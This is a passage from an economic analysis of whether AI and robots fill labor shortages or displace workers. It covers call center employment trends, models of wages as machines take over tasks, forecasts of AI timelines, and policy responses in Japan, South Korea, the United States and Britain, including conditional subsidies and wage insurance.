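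The Danish study compares people in the same occupation, so it can't detect a loss that affects chatbot users and nonusers in that occupation equally. Collective agreements, which probably slow any change in pay, cover about 82 percent of Danish workers, compared with about 12 percent of Americans. Broady and colleagues start their comparison in 2019, so it includes the pandemic boom in office work.

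Several clerical jobs rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it, so a study's result can depend on which ranking it uses.

The American studies agree that AI's effect on jobs depends on whether it needs a person to work with it. Makridis and Johnston find about 4 percent more jobs where it does. Where AI can do the task alone, they find no significant change in jobs and slightly lower total wages. The payroll study finds a similar split between occupations. AI seems to complement some office workers and substitute for others, and beginners are more often among those it substitutes for.

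### Call centers

Call centers are a good place to test the claim because their work consists mostly of language and companies count every call. In an early study of a large call center, an AI assistant that suggested replies raised issues resolved per hour by 15 percent. New and less skilled staff improved by 30 percent, while the most skilled did not improve.

This could relieve a real shortage, because a company that can't find experienced staff can hire beginners and have them working well sooner. But staff who resolve 15 percent more issues an hour need 13 percent fewer hours for the same number of issues, so employment falls unless customers bring more issues. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that they won't, because the number of calls to answer is fixed. It also says that a person costs $2 to $10 per call and that an AI system will cost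 pennies. Cheaper calls could lead companies to offer help that they now ration, but few people would phone their bank more often just because the bank pays less for each call.

According to the essay, automation had not gone further because the technology was not ready. A few companies had dismissed their call center staff and soon rehired them, and many customers strongly prefer to speak to a person.

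Worldwide employment in call centers has nonetheless begun to fall. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts it 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's quarterly data, which begin in 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of 70 quarters, and the most recent drop was the steepest. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office hiring is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't rule out other changes specific to call centers.

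In the Philippines, one of the main countries to which companies send this work, contact centers and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7 percent, for a total of 1.68 million. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the industry's association credits AI with a positive effect. The association has an interest in reporting good news, but nothing suggests that its count is wrong.

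Both sets of figures can be right. If global employment is shrinking while the Philippines adds jobs, other countries must be losing more than the total decline. Some of the work may be moving between countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when AI makes language less of an obstacle. AI that translates or helps a worker in Manila sound local would then eliminate jobs in Ohio and create them in the Philippines, where it complements workers. The association also counts business services other than answering calls, and its figures are for 2025, while Revelio's include the steeper fall of 2026.

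Low wages give Filipino workers only a little protection, because a machine saves less where labor is cheap. If a chatbot could handle a call for 50 cents, it would save 95 percent on a call that costs $10 and still 75 percent on one that costs $2. These jobs depend mainly on how many calls chatbots cannot yet handle.

Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that job growth is also weakening in the Philippines, while revenue from exported services is still rising. The wider outsourcing industry, with about 1.9 million workers, had aimed for 2.5 million by 2028 and now expects at most 2.14 million. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, sees the lower target as partly a correction of unrealistic hopes, since the old one required growth of 9.6 percent a year. American proposals to discourage companies from sending calls abroad may also hold back hiring. The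 difference of 360,000 jobs between the old target and the new maximum therefore does not measure how many jobs AI has prevented.

Little of this looks like a response to a labor shortage. TP, one of the largest call center companies, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cutting. The head of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent. Both examples point to a desire to spend less on staff, though a company could have trouble hiring as well.

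The jobs call center workers move to also suggest that employers are not short of their skills. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call center workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. If there were a shortage, more of those who left would probably have gotten a raise.

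In the United States, customer service employment has fallen mainly among young workers, while employment of older workers has held steady or grown. The government projects that customer service jobs will decline between 2024 and 2034, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025).

If a call center adopted AI because it could not hire enough staff, customers' waits should get shorter after that while the number of staff holds steady. Such centers are most likely in countries with a shrinking workforce, such as Japan.

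## If machines can do most tasks

A shortage helps workers because employers need people for work that machines can't do. Machines that drive on highways, lift nursing home residents or answer calls have so far left plenty of such work. Acemoglu and Restrepo's proof that aging does not push pay below its earlier level also assumes that some work will always require people. Once machines can do nearly everything, an employer who can't find a worker can use a machine, and a shortage no longer gives workers leverage. Economists have built newer models to determine when that happens.

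### When labor stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task humans can. They divide all work into small tasks that cannot easily replace one another, just as a restaurant can't replace a missing cook with another waiter. People can do every task, while machines can do only the simpler ones, up to a limit that keeps rising.

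Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 300 machines, and a machine does as much as a worker on any task it can do. If machines can do 60 tasks, firms put five machines on each, and the workers share the other 40 tasks, 2.5 to each. The tasks that only people can do then limit output, so an extra worker adds more than an extra machine, and a worker's wage is higher than the rent on a machine. If machines can do 75 tasks, every task has either four machines or four workers, and the wage equals the rent.

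If machines can do 90 of the 100 tasks, firms produce more by putting four workers on each of the other 10 and having the remaining 60 work alongside machines than by putting all 100 workers on those 10 tasks. The 60 can't earn more than machines would cost for the same work. Any of them could replace one of the 40 on the human tasks, so those 40 can't earn more either.

In general, labor loses its scarcity when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

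Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. With three machines per worker, the threshold is 75 percent. With nine, it is 90 percent, because firms can cover more tasks before their machines are spread as thinly as their workers. The table shows the resulting wage if a machine earns $10 an hour once labor has stopped being scarce, and if tasks are as hard to swap for one another as in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

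| Tasks machines can do, out of 100 | Hourly wage with 300 machines | Hourly wage with 900 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $22.50 | $32.40 |
| 60 | $20.41 | $40.00 |
| 70 | $14.02 | $43.14 |
| 80 | $10.00 | $32.40 |
| 90 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The wage falls long before machines can do everything. With 300 machines, the wage halves as the number of tasks they can do rises from 60 to 80. But if firms triple the number of machines over the same period, the wage rises by more than half. Workers therefore benefit from more machines, but past a certain point they lose as machines become able to do more tasks. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

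They simulate four outcomes of the race. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages roughly keep up. If machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before machines can do them all. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but some always remain for people. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when firms have built enough machines to make labor scarce again.

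These results assume that firms can keep adding machines. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, investment eventually stalls and labor is no longer scarce, even if some tasks always remain for people. But AI that speeds up research could raise productivity across the economy and raise wages again after a collapse.

### Pay when computers can do all work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power. (Restrepo, who also co-wrote the study of aging and robots, sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Computing power keeps growing but is limited, so the economy has to choose where to use it. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production or logistics. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary.

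In the long run, computers do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Nobody can then earn more than the value of the computing power that would replace them. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes computing power worth $15, no firm will pay the accountant $20 an hour. A shortage of accountants could raise their pay to $15 but no further. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power remains valuable, but they stop growing with the economy. If output grows from $100 billion to $10 trillion while total wages grow from $60 billion to $90 billion, workers are better off, but their share of output drops from 60 percent to less than 1 percent.

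Some supplementary work may always stay with people, but this doesn't make workers scarce. The work stays with them because they do it so cheaply that the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they can't earn less than that outside it. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two results have different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. In the example above, workers without machines would earn $10 an hour, the same as after full automation. Workers who earned $22.50 because machines did half the tasks would still lose more than half their pay.

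The proof also requires that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, people in the zone without AI have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both, though this may happen sooner for energy than for land.

### Fast and slow adoption

For today's workers, the path to AGI matters as much as the end point. Restrepo finds that if AI learns tasks faster than the economy can build computers, the transition is gradual and total wages keep rising. If computers are plentiful and progress depends on discovering how to automate each task, pay moves in jumps. People whose work AI can't yet do may earn large premiums until AI learns their last task, when their pay drops suddenly. This second case supports Andreessen's prediction that the remaining workers will be "at a premium", but the premium is temporary.

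Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, estimates how much workers can protect themselves by changing occupations. Robots and conventional software have spread gradually since 1985, and moves between occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the resulting shifts in labor demand. The rest lowered relative pay in the affected occupations. If AI became as widespread by 2030, these moves would absorb less than a third of the shift at first, and another third over the following two decades. Changing occupations would make up for about a third of the lost relative pay, compared with half when adoption was gradual.

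Moving to a new occupation is hard because AI affects many jobs that require similar skills. An analyst who loses work to AI would most easily become another kind of analyst, but demand for other analysts is falling too. Fan's results for AI come from a simulation and concern relative pay across occupations, so they don't show how many jobs the whole economy would lose.

### A race between aging and machines

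The version of the claim about aging similarly depends on relative speed, because machines may reduce the need for workers faster than retirement reduces their number. Suppose a country has 100 units of work and enough workers to do 90, ignoring differences between occupations. Its workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, and machines take over 3 more units each year.

After four years, people still have to do 88 units and there are workers for about 86.5. After five, people have to do 85 and there are workers for 85.6, so the shortage has ended. After ten, there are workers for 81.4 units but only 70 left to do, a surplus of about 11. Of the 30 units that machines have taken over by then, about 19 would have gone undone for lack of workers. People would have done the other 11. The same machines therefore first fill a shortage and later replace workers, although the population never stops aging.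 (The surplus is measured at the going wage. Lower pay might persuade employers to hire some of the 11.)

Growing demand delays the surplus:

| Growth in the work to be done | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years | Shortage ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Surplus of 0.6 | Surplus of 11.4 | Year 5 |
| 1 percent a year | Shortage of 4.5 | Surplus of 0.9 | Year 10 |
| 2 percent a year | Shortage of 9.8 | Shortage of 10.5 | Never |
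| 2 percent a year, with machines speeding up | Shortage of 6.5 | Surplus of 7.3 | Year 8 |

When demand grows at 2 percent, new work and retirements together open up about three units a year. Machines take over the same amount, so the shortage persists. In the last row, machines take over 3 units in the first year, then 10 percent more each year. A country's long-term labor shortage therefore depends heavily on whether machines improve at a steady or increasing pace.

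### Reasons people might stay in demand

The most common reason for optimism is that new jobs keep appearing, as the occupations created since 1940 show. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly combine old tasks in new ways. For example, a prompt engineer writes instructions for AI systems. The job involves deciding what the result should look like, writing a draft, reading the output and judging it, all of which people did before AI existed. A machine that can do each of these tasks can do the new job as soon as it appears. But if even one essential task remains beyond machines, new jobs can form around it, so the reply fully applies only when automation is nearly complete.

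People may also want other people to do certain work even when machines do it equally well. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible, but they doubt the preference would last if AI judges, for example, proved much fairer than human ones. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse superior medical care for a sick child because it lacks the human touch. That argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for live music, where the performer is part of what people pay for. The bigger difficulty is that a preference for people may not preserve many jobs. Many callers already prefer to speak to a person, but call centers are still shrinking.

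Adoption may be slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey that included 69 leading economists, some respondents noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that data centers and power plants take years to build. Delay would give workers time to change occupations, and Fan's results suggest that this time is valuable. But delay only postpones the threshold, and employers can rent AI software without rebuilding anything. Governments could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, holding automation back starting in the fourteenth year keeps wages growing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

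Physical work may be the last to be automated. Walking over uneven ground is effortless for people but takes a great deal of computing, and humanoid robots still do little useful work. In Restrepo's account, machines could do physical work too, given enough computing power and energy. Physical workers could also become less scarce before robots can do their jobs. If AI took over most office work, some former office workers would become truck drivers or nursing aides, which would ease shortages in those occupations but also hold down their pay. Fan's results suggest that such moves between very different kinds of work would be slow.

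### How close current systems are

Nobody has measured how near the economy is to Korinek and Suh's threshold. For their simulation, they choose starting values that make the labor share 66 percent, which implies that machines can already do about 61 percent of tasks and that labor would stop being scarce at about 82 percent. Fan asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to rate 19,200 work tasks, and it judged that AI could do about a third. That figure isn't comparable to Korinek and Suh's 61 percent, because their tasks are much smaller and their figure includes what ordinary machines do.

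Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most office work differ by decades. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would probably prefer AI systems doing research without humans to the best human researchers working without AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that some other forecasters also shortened their timelines after METR's estimate, but that many skeptics remain.

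The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, is at the late end of the forecasts. Experts saw an 80 percent chance that AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100, and if so, expected it around 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047. Under the survey's definition, the AI could cost up to five times as much as a human worker. At that price, few employers would choose it over people they could hire, but some would use it for jobs they couldn't fill, so AI would at first relieve shortages without displacing many workers.

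Both groups have misjudged the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the speed they had predicted for 2025, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The experts underestimated the pace. They predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. METR put an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

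The early forecast is about white-collar work, while the economists' survey also covers physical jobs. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance that by 2030 AI will surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, with robots that can work in any home or factory. In that case, they expect the share of American adults who have or are looking for a job to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. They attribute about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. That would be a large loss, but far from the collapse in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenarios.

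In the full paper on the economists' survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they have different views on the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they have different views on when it will arrive. If so, even an accurate forecast of AI's abilities in 2030 would not resolve most of the disagreement about jobs.

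## How talk of shortages shapes policy

Governments cannot wait for economists to settle those disagreements. They are already deciding how much to spend on AI and robots and what to offer workers who lose out, and many of them justify their plans with a labor shortage. The case for moving fast and protecting lightly comes down to a short argument:

1. Workers are missing.
2. Machines will do only the missing work.
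3. Faster deployment therefore costs no jobs.
4. Protections for workers can therefore be light.

Hardly anyone states all four steps together. Officials usually mention a shortage, present machines as the remedy and leave the rest unstated. Fortune (2026) comes closer than most when it describes the plans of Japan's industry ministry, under which robots would not take people's jobs but end up "filling the ones no one wants".

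### Where each step can fail

Higher pay can help one employer find workers, but it cannot solve a shortage across a whole country that is losing them. Fortune reports that Japan's working-age population will probably shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades, so a trade there that raises its pay will mostly draw people from other trades. Higher pay is a more plausible remedy for an American trucking company that loses 90 percent of its drivers every year, because a shrinking workforce does little to explain that turnover.

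Even where workers are scarce, employers can use money-saving machines for jobs that people are applying for as well as for unfilled ones. *S. Korea* (Cho, 2026) reports that AI has replaced roughly a tenth of tasks at about seven in ten South Korean companies. AI may ease the effects of aging there over the long term, but the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the country's immediate problem as a severe employment crisis among young people.

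Defenders of the claim can answer that employers who are short of staff have the strongest reason to buy machines. In a 2024 survey by Reuters and Nikkei, labor shortages were the main reason Japanese firms gave for moving toward automation, which is believable in a country with so few unemployed people. The survey shows that machines often go to employers with vacancies, but not that they do only the work those employers can't find people to do.

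The third step ignores avoided hiring and the years after a shortage ends, when the machines are still there. Supporters of automation reply that going slowly also leads to job losses. Evan Beard, who runs a robot maker, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that manufacturers that don't adopt robots "will shrink, cut jobs, or close altogether". According to Beard (2026), China installed nearly nine times as many robots as the United States in 2024. This argument has real force for factories that compete with Chinese ones, though Beard has a financial interest in making it. It has little force for nursing homes and hospital wards, because their patients cannot easily go abroad. It also doesn't depend on a shortage, since a factory with plenty of applicants would have the same reason to automate.

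The last step does not follow even if the other three are true. If machines displace nobody, a promise to compensate displaced workers costs almost nothing, so a government that believes the claim has little to lose by making one. Other protections can do harm even if nobody loses a job. For example, a staffing minimum can force a hospital that is short of nurses to close beds. The argument for light protection is therefore reasonable when applied to rules that limit how employers use machines, but weak when applied to payments that begin only when somebody is worse off.

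### Four remedies for the same vacancy

Higher pay, training, immigration or machines can end a labor shortage, but the words people use to describe it make some of these remedies easy to overlook. The phrase "talent shortage" suggests that workers lack skills, so training seems the natural remedy. Describing the vacancies as jobs that nobody wants treats pay and conditions as fixed, which leaves immigrants and robots to fill them. Jensen Huang's phrase "AI immigrants" combines the two. Blaming a falling population makes higher pay seem pointless. Someone who described the same vacancies as underpaid jobs would ask who sets the pay.

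Official texts from 2025 and 2026 show how differently governments describe the problem.

| Government text | Description of the problem | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI plans, 2025 and 2026 | Falling population and regional labor shortages | AI and robots, with retraining |
| South Korea's growth plan, 2025 | Aging and slowing growth | AI in factories, services and government |
| US talent strategy, 2025 | Talent shortages and people outside the workforce | Training led by employers |
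| British immigration white paper, 2025 | Too much recruitment from abroad | Domestic recruits, training and better pay in care |

Japan makes the shortage argument most openly. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) gives "acute labor shortages across regions" as a reason for Japan to face AI ahead of the rest of the world. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the office goes further and argues that AI can be expected to do more good in Japan because the country is short of workers.

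Both plans also list "stagnant wages" next to population decline among the country's longstanding problems. But if workers have become scarce and employers are free to bid for them, pay should rise. Years of flat pay suggest that something else held it down, such as the fees that the government sets for nursing homes, or employers' power over wages. The Cabinet Office aims to create "Advanced Essential Workers", who would use digital technology to earn more than essential workers do now. In this plan, higher pay would follow the technology, and the government does not treat it as a way to fill the posts.

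Japan's robot policy is meant to win a share of the world market as well as ease labor shortages. The Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略* ("AI Robotics Strategy"), a summary of a plan that ministries agreed on in March 2026, justifies early deployment by the rising demand that structural labor shortages create. A summary from May states the deployment goal as a number, 10 million AI robots in 18 fields by 2040. The government also wants more than 30 percent of the world market for versatile robots, which it expects to reach about 60 trillion yen by then. According to the full strategy, earlier robot plans disappointed partly because demand at home was never enough to sustain mass production. The government now intends to create that demand by supporting buyers and by buying robots itself for disaster relief, construction and defense. Japan would therefore have a reason to put robots into its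 workplaces even if applicants were plentiful.

The government's target of ten million robots does not show whether they would fill vacancies or replace people, because it does not set how much work each robot must do. If the working-age population shrinks at an even pace, it will be about 10.5 million smaller by 2040, and if four in five of those people would have worked, Japan will have about 8.4 million fewer workers. Ten million robots that each did a third of a person's work would make up for about 40 percent of that loss. If each did the work of 2.5 people, as a driverless truck that runs day and night might, the robots would do about three times the work of the missing people.

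In the full strategy, Japanese officials expect robots to increasingly complement and substitute for labor in the medium to long term. They conclude that Japan must be able to make the software and key parts itself for economic security. Labor shortages are one of several factors that determine where robots are used. Officials also choose the first tasks partly by what is technically easy, so patrolling and moving things come first, and work that needs dexterity comes after about 2030.

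South Korea's government made an even stronger claim when it announced 30 technology projects in August 2025, calling AI "our only breakthrough that can reverse the decline in growth," according to Dawn's *Korea maps 30 AI, deep tech projects to reignite economy*. Officials projected that AI could raise productivity by up to 3.2 percent and national output by up to 12.6 percent, and they gave the aging population as one reason to hurry. If AI is the only breakthrough, there is no need to weigh it against higher immigration or better pay to draw people back into the workforce. Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government approved a 99-task plan that aims for first place in AI for robots and other machines by 2030.

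The US government uses talk of shortages to argue for training. *America's Talent Strategy* (2025), from the Departments of Labor, Commerce and Education, calls for federal money to support employer-led training to fill "talent shortages in priority industries". It counts more than 21 million Americans aged 25 to 54 who neither work nor look for work, although many of them are raising children, studying or ill. It would also reserve the training for people who may legally work in the United States, and immigration is not among its remedies. Throughout, it presents high wages as the reward for workers who complete the right course, but it does not advise employers who cannot find staff because of low pay to raise it.

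American officials describe AI as a source of opportunity. Deputy Secretary of Labor Keith Sonderling calls it a tool that can unlock new high-paying jobs in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*. The argument that machines can fill labor shortages comes up more often in Congress. The economist Susan Helper (2026) told the same subcommittee as Beard that American manufacturing has a labor supply problem and a competitiveness problem, and that robots could address both if companies deploy them "thoughtfully".

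Britain, like Japan, struggles to find care workers, but it has chosen different remedies. In a May 2025 white paper, *Restoring Control over the Immigration System*, the government announced that it would end the recruitment of care workers from abroad. It argued that employers in several sectors had used foreign recruits instead of training people at home. To fill care jobs, it is relying on domestic recruitment and a national pay agreement due to take effect in 2028. Care homes that lose their foreign recruits before pay goes up may be shorter of staff, and public budgets will have to cover much of the raise. Still, Britain's approach shows that robots are not the only possible response to a shortage of elder-care workers.

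The wording of policy documents deserves only limited weight. An office in charge of AI policy will naturally propose AI, but Japan's government has also admitted more foreign care workers under a separate law. Governments may also choose a remedy and then describe the problem to suit it. The British government wanted less immigration before it wrote the white paper.

### Does the wording change minds?

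An experiment could separate the effect of talk about shortages from the politics behind it. Researchers would tell one random group that a nursing home is buying robots and another that it is buying robots for jobs it cannot fill, then ask both whether the government should subsidize the purchase. The best-known experiments are similar to this one.

In *Countering Public Opposition to Immigration* (2022), Facchini, Margalit and Nakata gave a large random sample of people in Japan information about the potential social and economic benefits of immigration. Support for admitting more immigrants rose substantially, and a smaller effect remained about ten days later. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Zhang ran three experiments telling American workers how automation threatens jobs. The workers believed it, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change.

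Together these results suggest that describing immigrants as a solution to a national problem can win support, and that warnings about machines do not easily lead people to demand protection. That would give talk of shortages an advantage over talk of job losses. This is a guess, because findings about immigrants may not apply to robots, and the two studies took place in different countries and measured different opinions.

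The robot industry evidently thinks public opinion matters. Robots for America, a coalition of companies, wants to move the conversation about automation "from fear to facts", according to Robotics 24/7's *Robots for America launches national coalition to advance U.S. robotics deployment policy*. ITIF likewise urges politicians to rebut claims that AI destroys jobs, arguing that fearful workers oppose things such as data centers and new software at work.

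### Faster adoption or stronger workers

The case for faster AI adoption is strongest in countries that are aging quickly. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Korea* reports that South Korea has the world's lowest fertility rate and expects its population to halve over the next six decades. Fewer workers have to support more pensioners, so living standards will fall unless each worker produces more. Slides presented at RIETI, a Japanese research institute, estimate that South Korea could add about one percentage point to annual growth in the medium term, enough to offset the drag from aging. That estimate includes gains from more and better-trained workers as well as from machines and new technology, so it is not a forecast for AI alone.

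A country with many pensioners benefits from higher productivity even if machines displace some workers instead of filling vacancies, as long as it finds those workers other jobs and taxes some of the gains. ITIF makes a similar argument for the United States. It wants Congress to adopt a national plan that uses taxes, trade policy, research money, training and lighter regulation to get more companies to use AI.

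Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute blame weak pay growth on changes such as the erosion of the federal minimum wage, not on technology. They conclude that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. ITIF and the Economic Policy Institute therefore agree that machines are not the main danger, but they disagree about whether workers will get their share of the gains without more bargaining power.

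In the invented town, the employer that set its own wage ended up with 40 workers at $30 an hour and 40 machines at $40 an hour. If a union contract or a legal minimum sets the wage at $38, 72 people will work. Each costs less than a machine, so the employer hires all 72, keeps only 8 machines, and produces as much as before. Employment rises by 32 jobs, pay rises by $8 an hour, and the employer's surplus falls from $2,000 to $1,744 an hour. In this case Bivens and Zipperer are right, and a subsidy for machines would have addressed the wrong problem.

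But at $42 an hour a worker costs more than a machine, and the employer would hire nobody whose whole job the machine can do. If machines fall to $30, the same happens at any wage above $30. Wage bargaining works only below the price of the machine, so it helps less as machines get cheaper. Unions can still bargain over other matters, such as how fast an employer introduces machines and who gets retrained. In South Korea, a union and the government have begun monthly talks on automation, after Hyundai confirmed plans to mass-produce humanoid robots by 2028 for its assembly lines. According to Digital Watch's *South Korea launches labour–government body to address AI automation pressures*, the union wants stronger protections for workers affected by restructuring, and officials have promised to consider employees' views.

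### Subsidies with conditions

A government that doesn't know whether a machine will fill a vacancy or replace a worker can attach conditions to its subsidies. In the town, the employer with a regulated wage of $35 kept all 60 workers and added 20 machines at $40. Suppose the government now pays a quarter of the machines' cost without conditions, so a machine costs the employer $30, less than a worker. If the machine can do the whole job, the employer will run 100 machines and employ nobody. The subsidy, meant to fill 30 vacancies, would then eliminate 60 jobs.

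If the subsidy goes only to employers that keep their staff, the employer keeps its 60 workers and adds 40 machines. Its surplus is $2,200 an hour, compared with $1,900 without any subsidy, so it still has a reason to accept. The government spends $400 an hour instead of $1,000 because it pays for fewer machines. Real machines seldom do a whole job, so neither the job losses nor the protection would be this large, but the same reasoning applies to any subsidy that makes a machine cheaper than a worker.

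Japan already ties some subsidies to pay increases. The Cabinet Office's 2026 plan includes the Large-Scale Growth Investment Subsidies, which help small and mid-sized companies build and equip new sites. A company that takes the money must raise average pay at a set rate or repay part of the subsidy. An older labor ministry program pays part of the cost of new equipment for small firms that raise their lowest wage. It's hard to know how much these conditions raise pay, because firms that were going to raise it anyway are the most likely to apply.

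A condition on staff numbers also has to count hours. Otherwise, a Japanese nursing home could replace a full-time employee with two part-timers and report a larger staff. A rule against cutting staff would still allow a company to double its sales without adding workers, as Amazon's automation team hoped to do in the United States.

### Reporting and review dates

Public reporting would make avoided hiring visible, but early results are discouraging. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers to mark on their layoff notices whether automation was a reason, and in the first year hardly any said it was. Yet employers across the country gave AI as a reason for tens of thousands of announced job cuts in May 2026 alone. Companies seem more willing to cite AI to investors than on an official form. The bill by Senators Hawley and Warner would ask companies to report the posts they decided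 not to refill because of AI, which would be even harder to verify.

Asking employers for facts would be more reliable than asking for reasons. A company can report when it bought a system, which jobs it uses the system for, and how many people it hired into those jobs each quarter. Statisticians could then compare the company with similar ones that bought the same system later, as Raymond and Dillon did with Copilot. Teddy Tawil also recommends better data collection, because it is useful whichever forecast turns out to be right.

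South Korea has gone furthest in planning to monitor the labor market. In July 2026 its labor ministry presented the first employment plan required by a new law on industrial transitions. The plan includes a dashboard, modeled on one at Stanford University, that will track AI's effect on jobs by industry. Financial News' *'AI Shock' Job Dashboard to Be Launched* (2026) reports that the dashboard should start in the second half of 2027 at the earliest and by 2028 at the latest. The ministry will also assess industries at risk over one year and over five years, and has promised to review conditions every year with employers and unions. The plan's effects are not yet known, and the dashboard's warnings will help only if the government has decided how to respond to them.

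Japan's Cabinet Office intends to review its AI plan every year, in principle, and to study AI as both a substitute for workers and a complement to them. The ministries will revise the targets for robots based on technical progress and deployment. They could also consider the labor market, since the government already publishes the number of openings per applicant for each occupation. For example, support for care robots could continue as long as elder care has many more openings than applicants.

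In 2025 the British government drew up a temporary list of occupations for which employers could recruit abroad. It set the list to expire at the end of 2026 and asked its Migration Advisory Committee which occupations should stay on it. Employers that want to hire foreign workers therefore have to show that a shortage persists, while employers that buy robots with public money usually do not.

A rule based on vacancies alone would reward employers that cut pay. When the town's wage-setting employer cut pay from $35 to $30, its vacancies rose from 30 to 60, so it would have qualified for twice as much help. The rule would also have to take pay into account, with support continuing only where pay has kept up with similar work or where a public budget limits pay. Reviews also work better for rented software than for robots, because robots go on working after a subsidy ends.

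### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one. Suppose a call center worker who earned $40,000 a year finds work at $30,000. A program that covers half the loss for two years would pay $5,000 a year. Wage insurance costs nothing if AI only fills vacancies and pays more as AI displaces more people, so the government does not have to know in advance which will happen. Tawil recommends testing it on a small scale for this reason.

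The United States has had such a program for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It covered up to half of their lost pay, to a maximum of $10,000 over two years, if their new job paid no more than $50,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below the age cutoff. Eligible workers found work sooner and earned more over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The extra taxes they paid and the savings on unemployment benefits covered the cost of the program. Congress nevertheless let the wider trade program lapse in July 2022, so it no longer takes in new groups of workers.

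These are encouraging results, but they come from older workers at a time when many other employers were hiring. If AI reduced demand in many related occupations at once, as Fan's simulation suggests it might, fewer people would find a new job with wages for the insurance to top up. The insurance would also do nothing for people who were never hired, because they have no earlier salary to insure. In the American payroll data, the shortfall is concentrated among people aged 22 to 25. Paid apprenticeships, which the US departments want to expand, come closer to what they need, because an employer has to hire an apprentice before the training can start.
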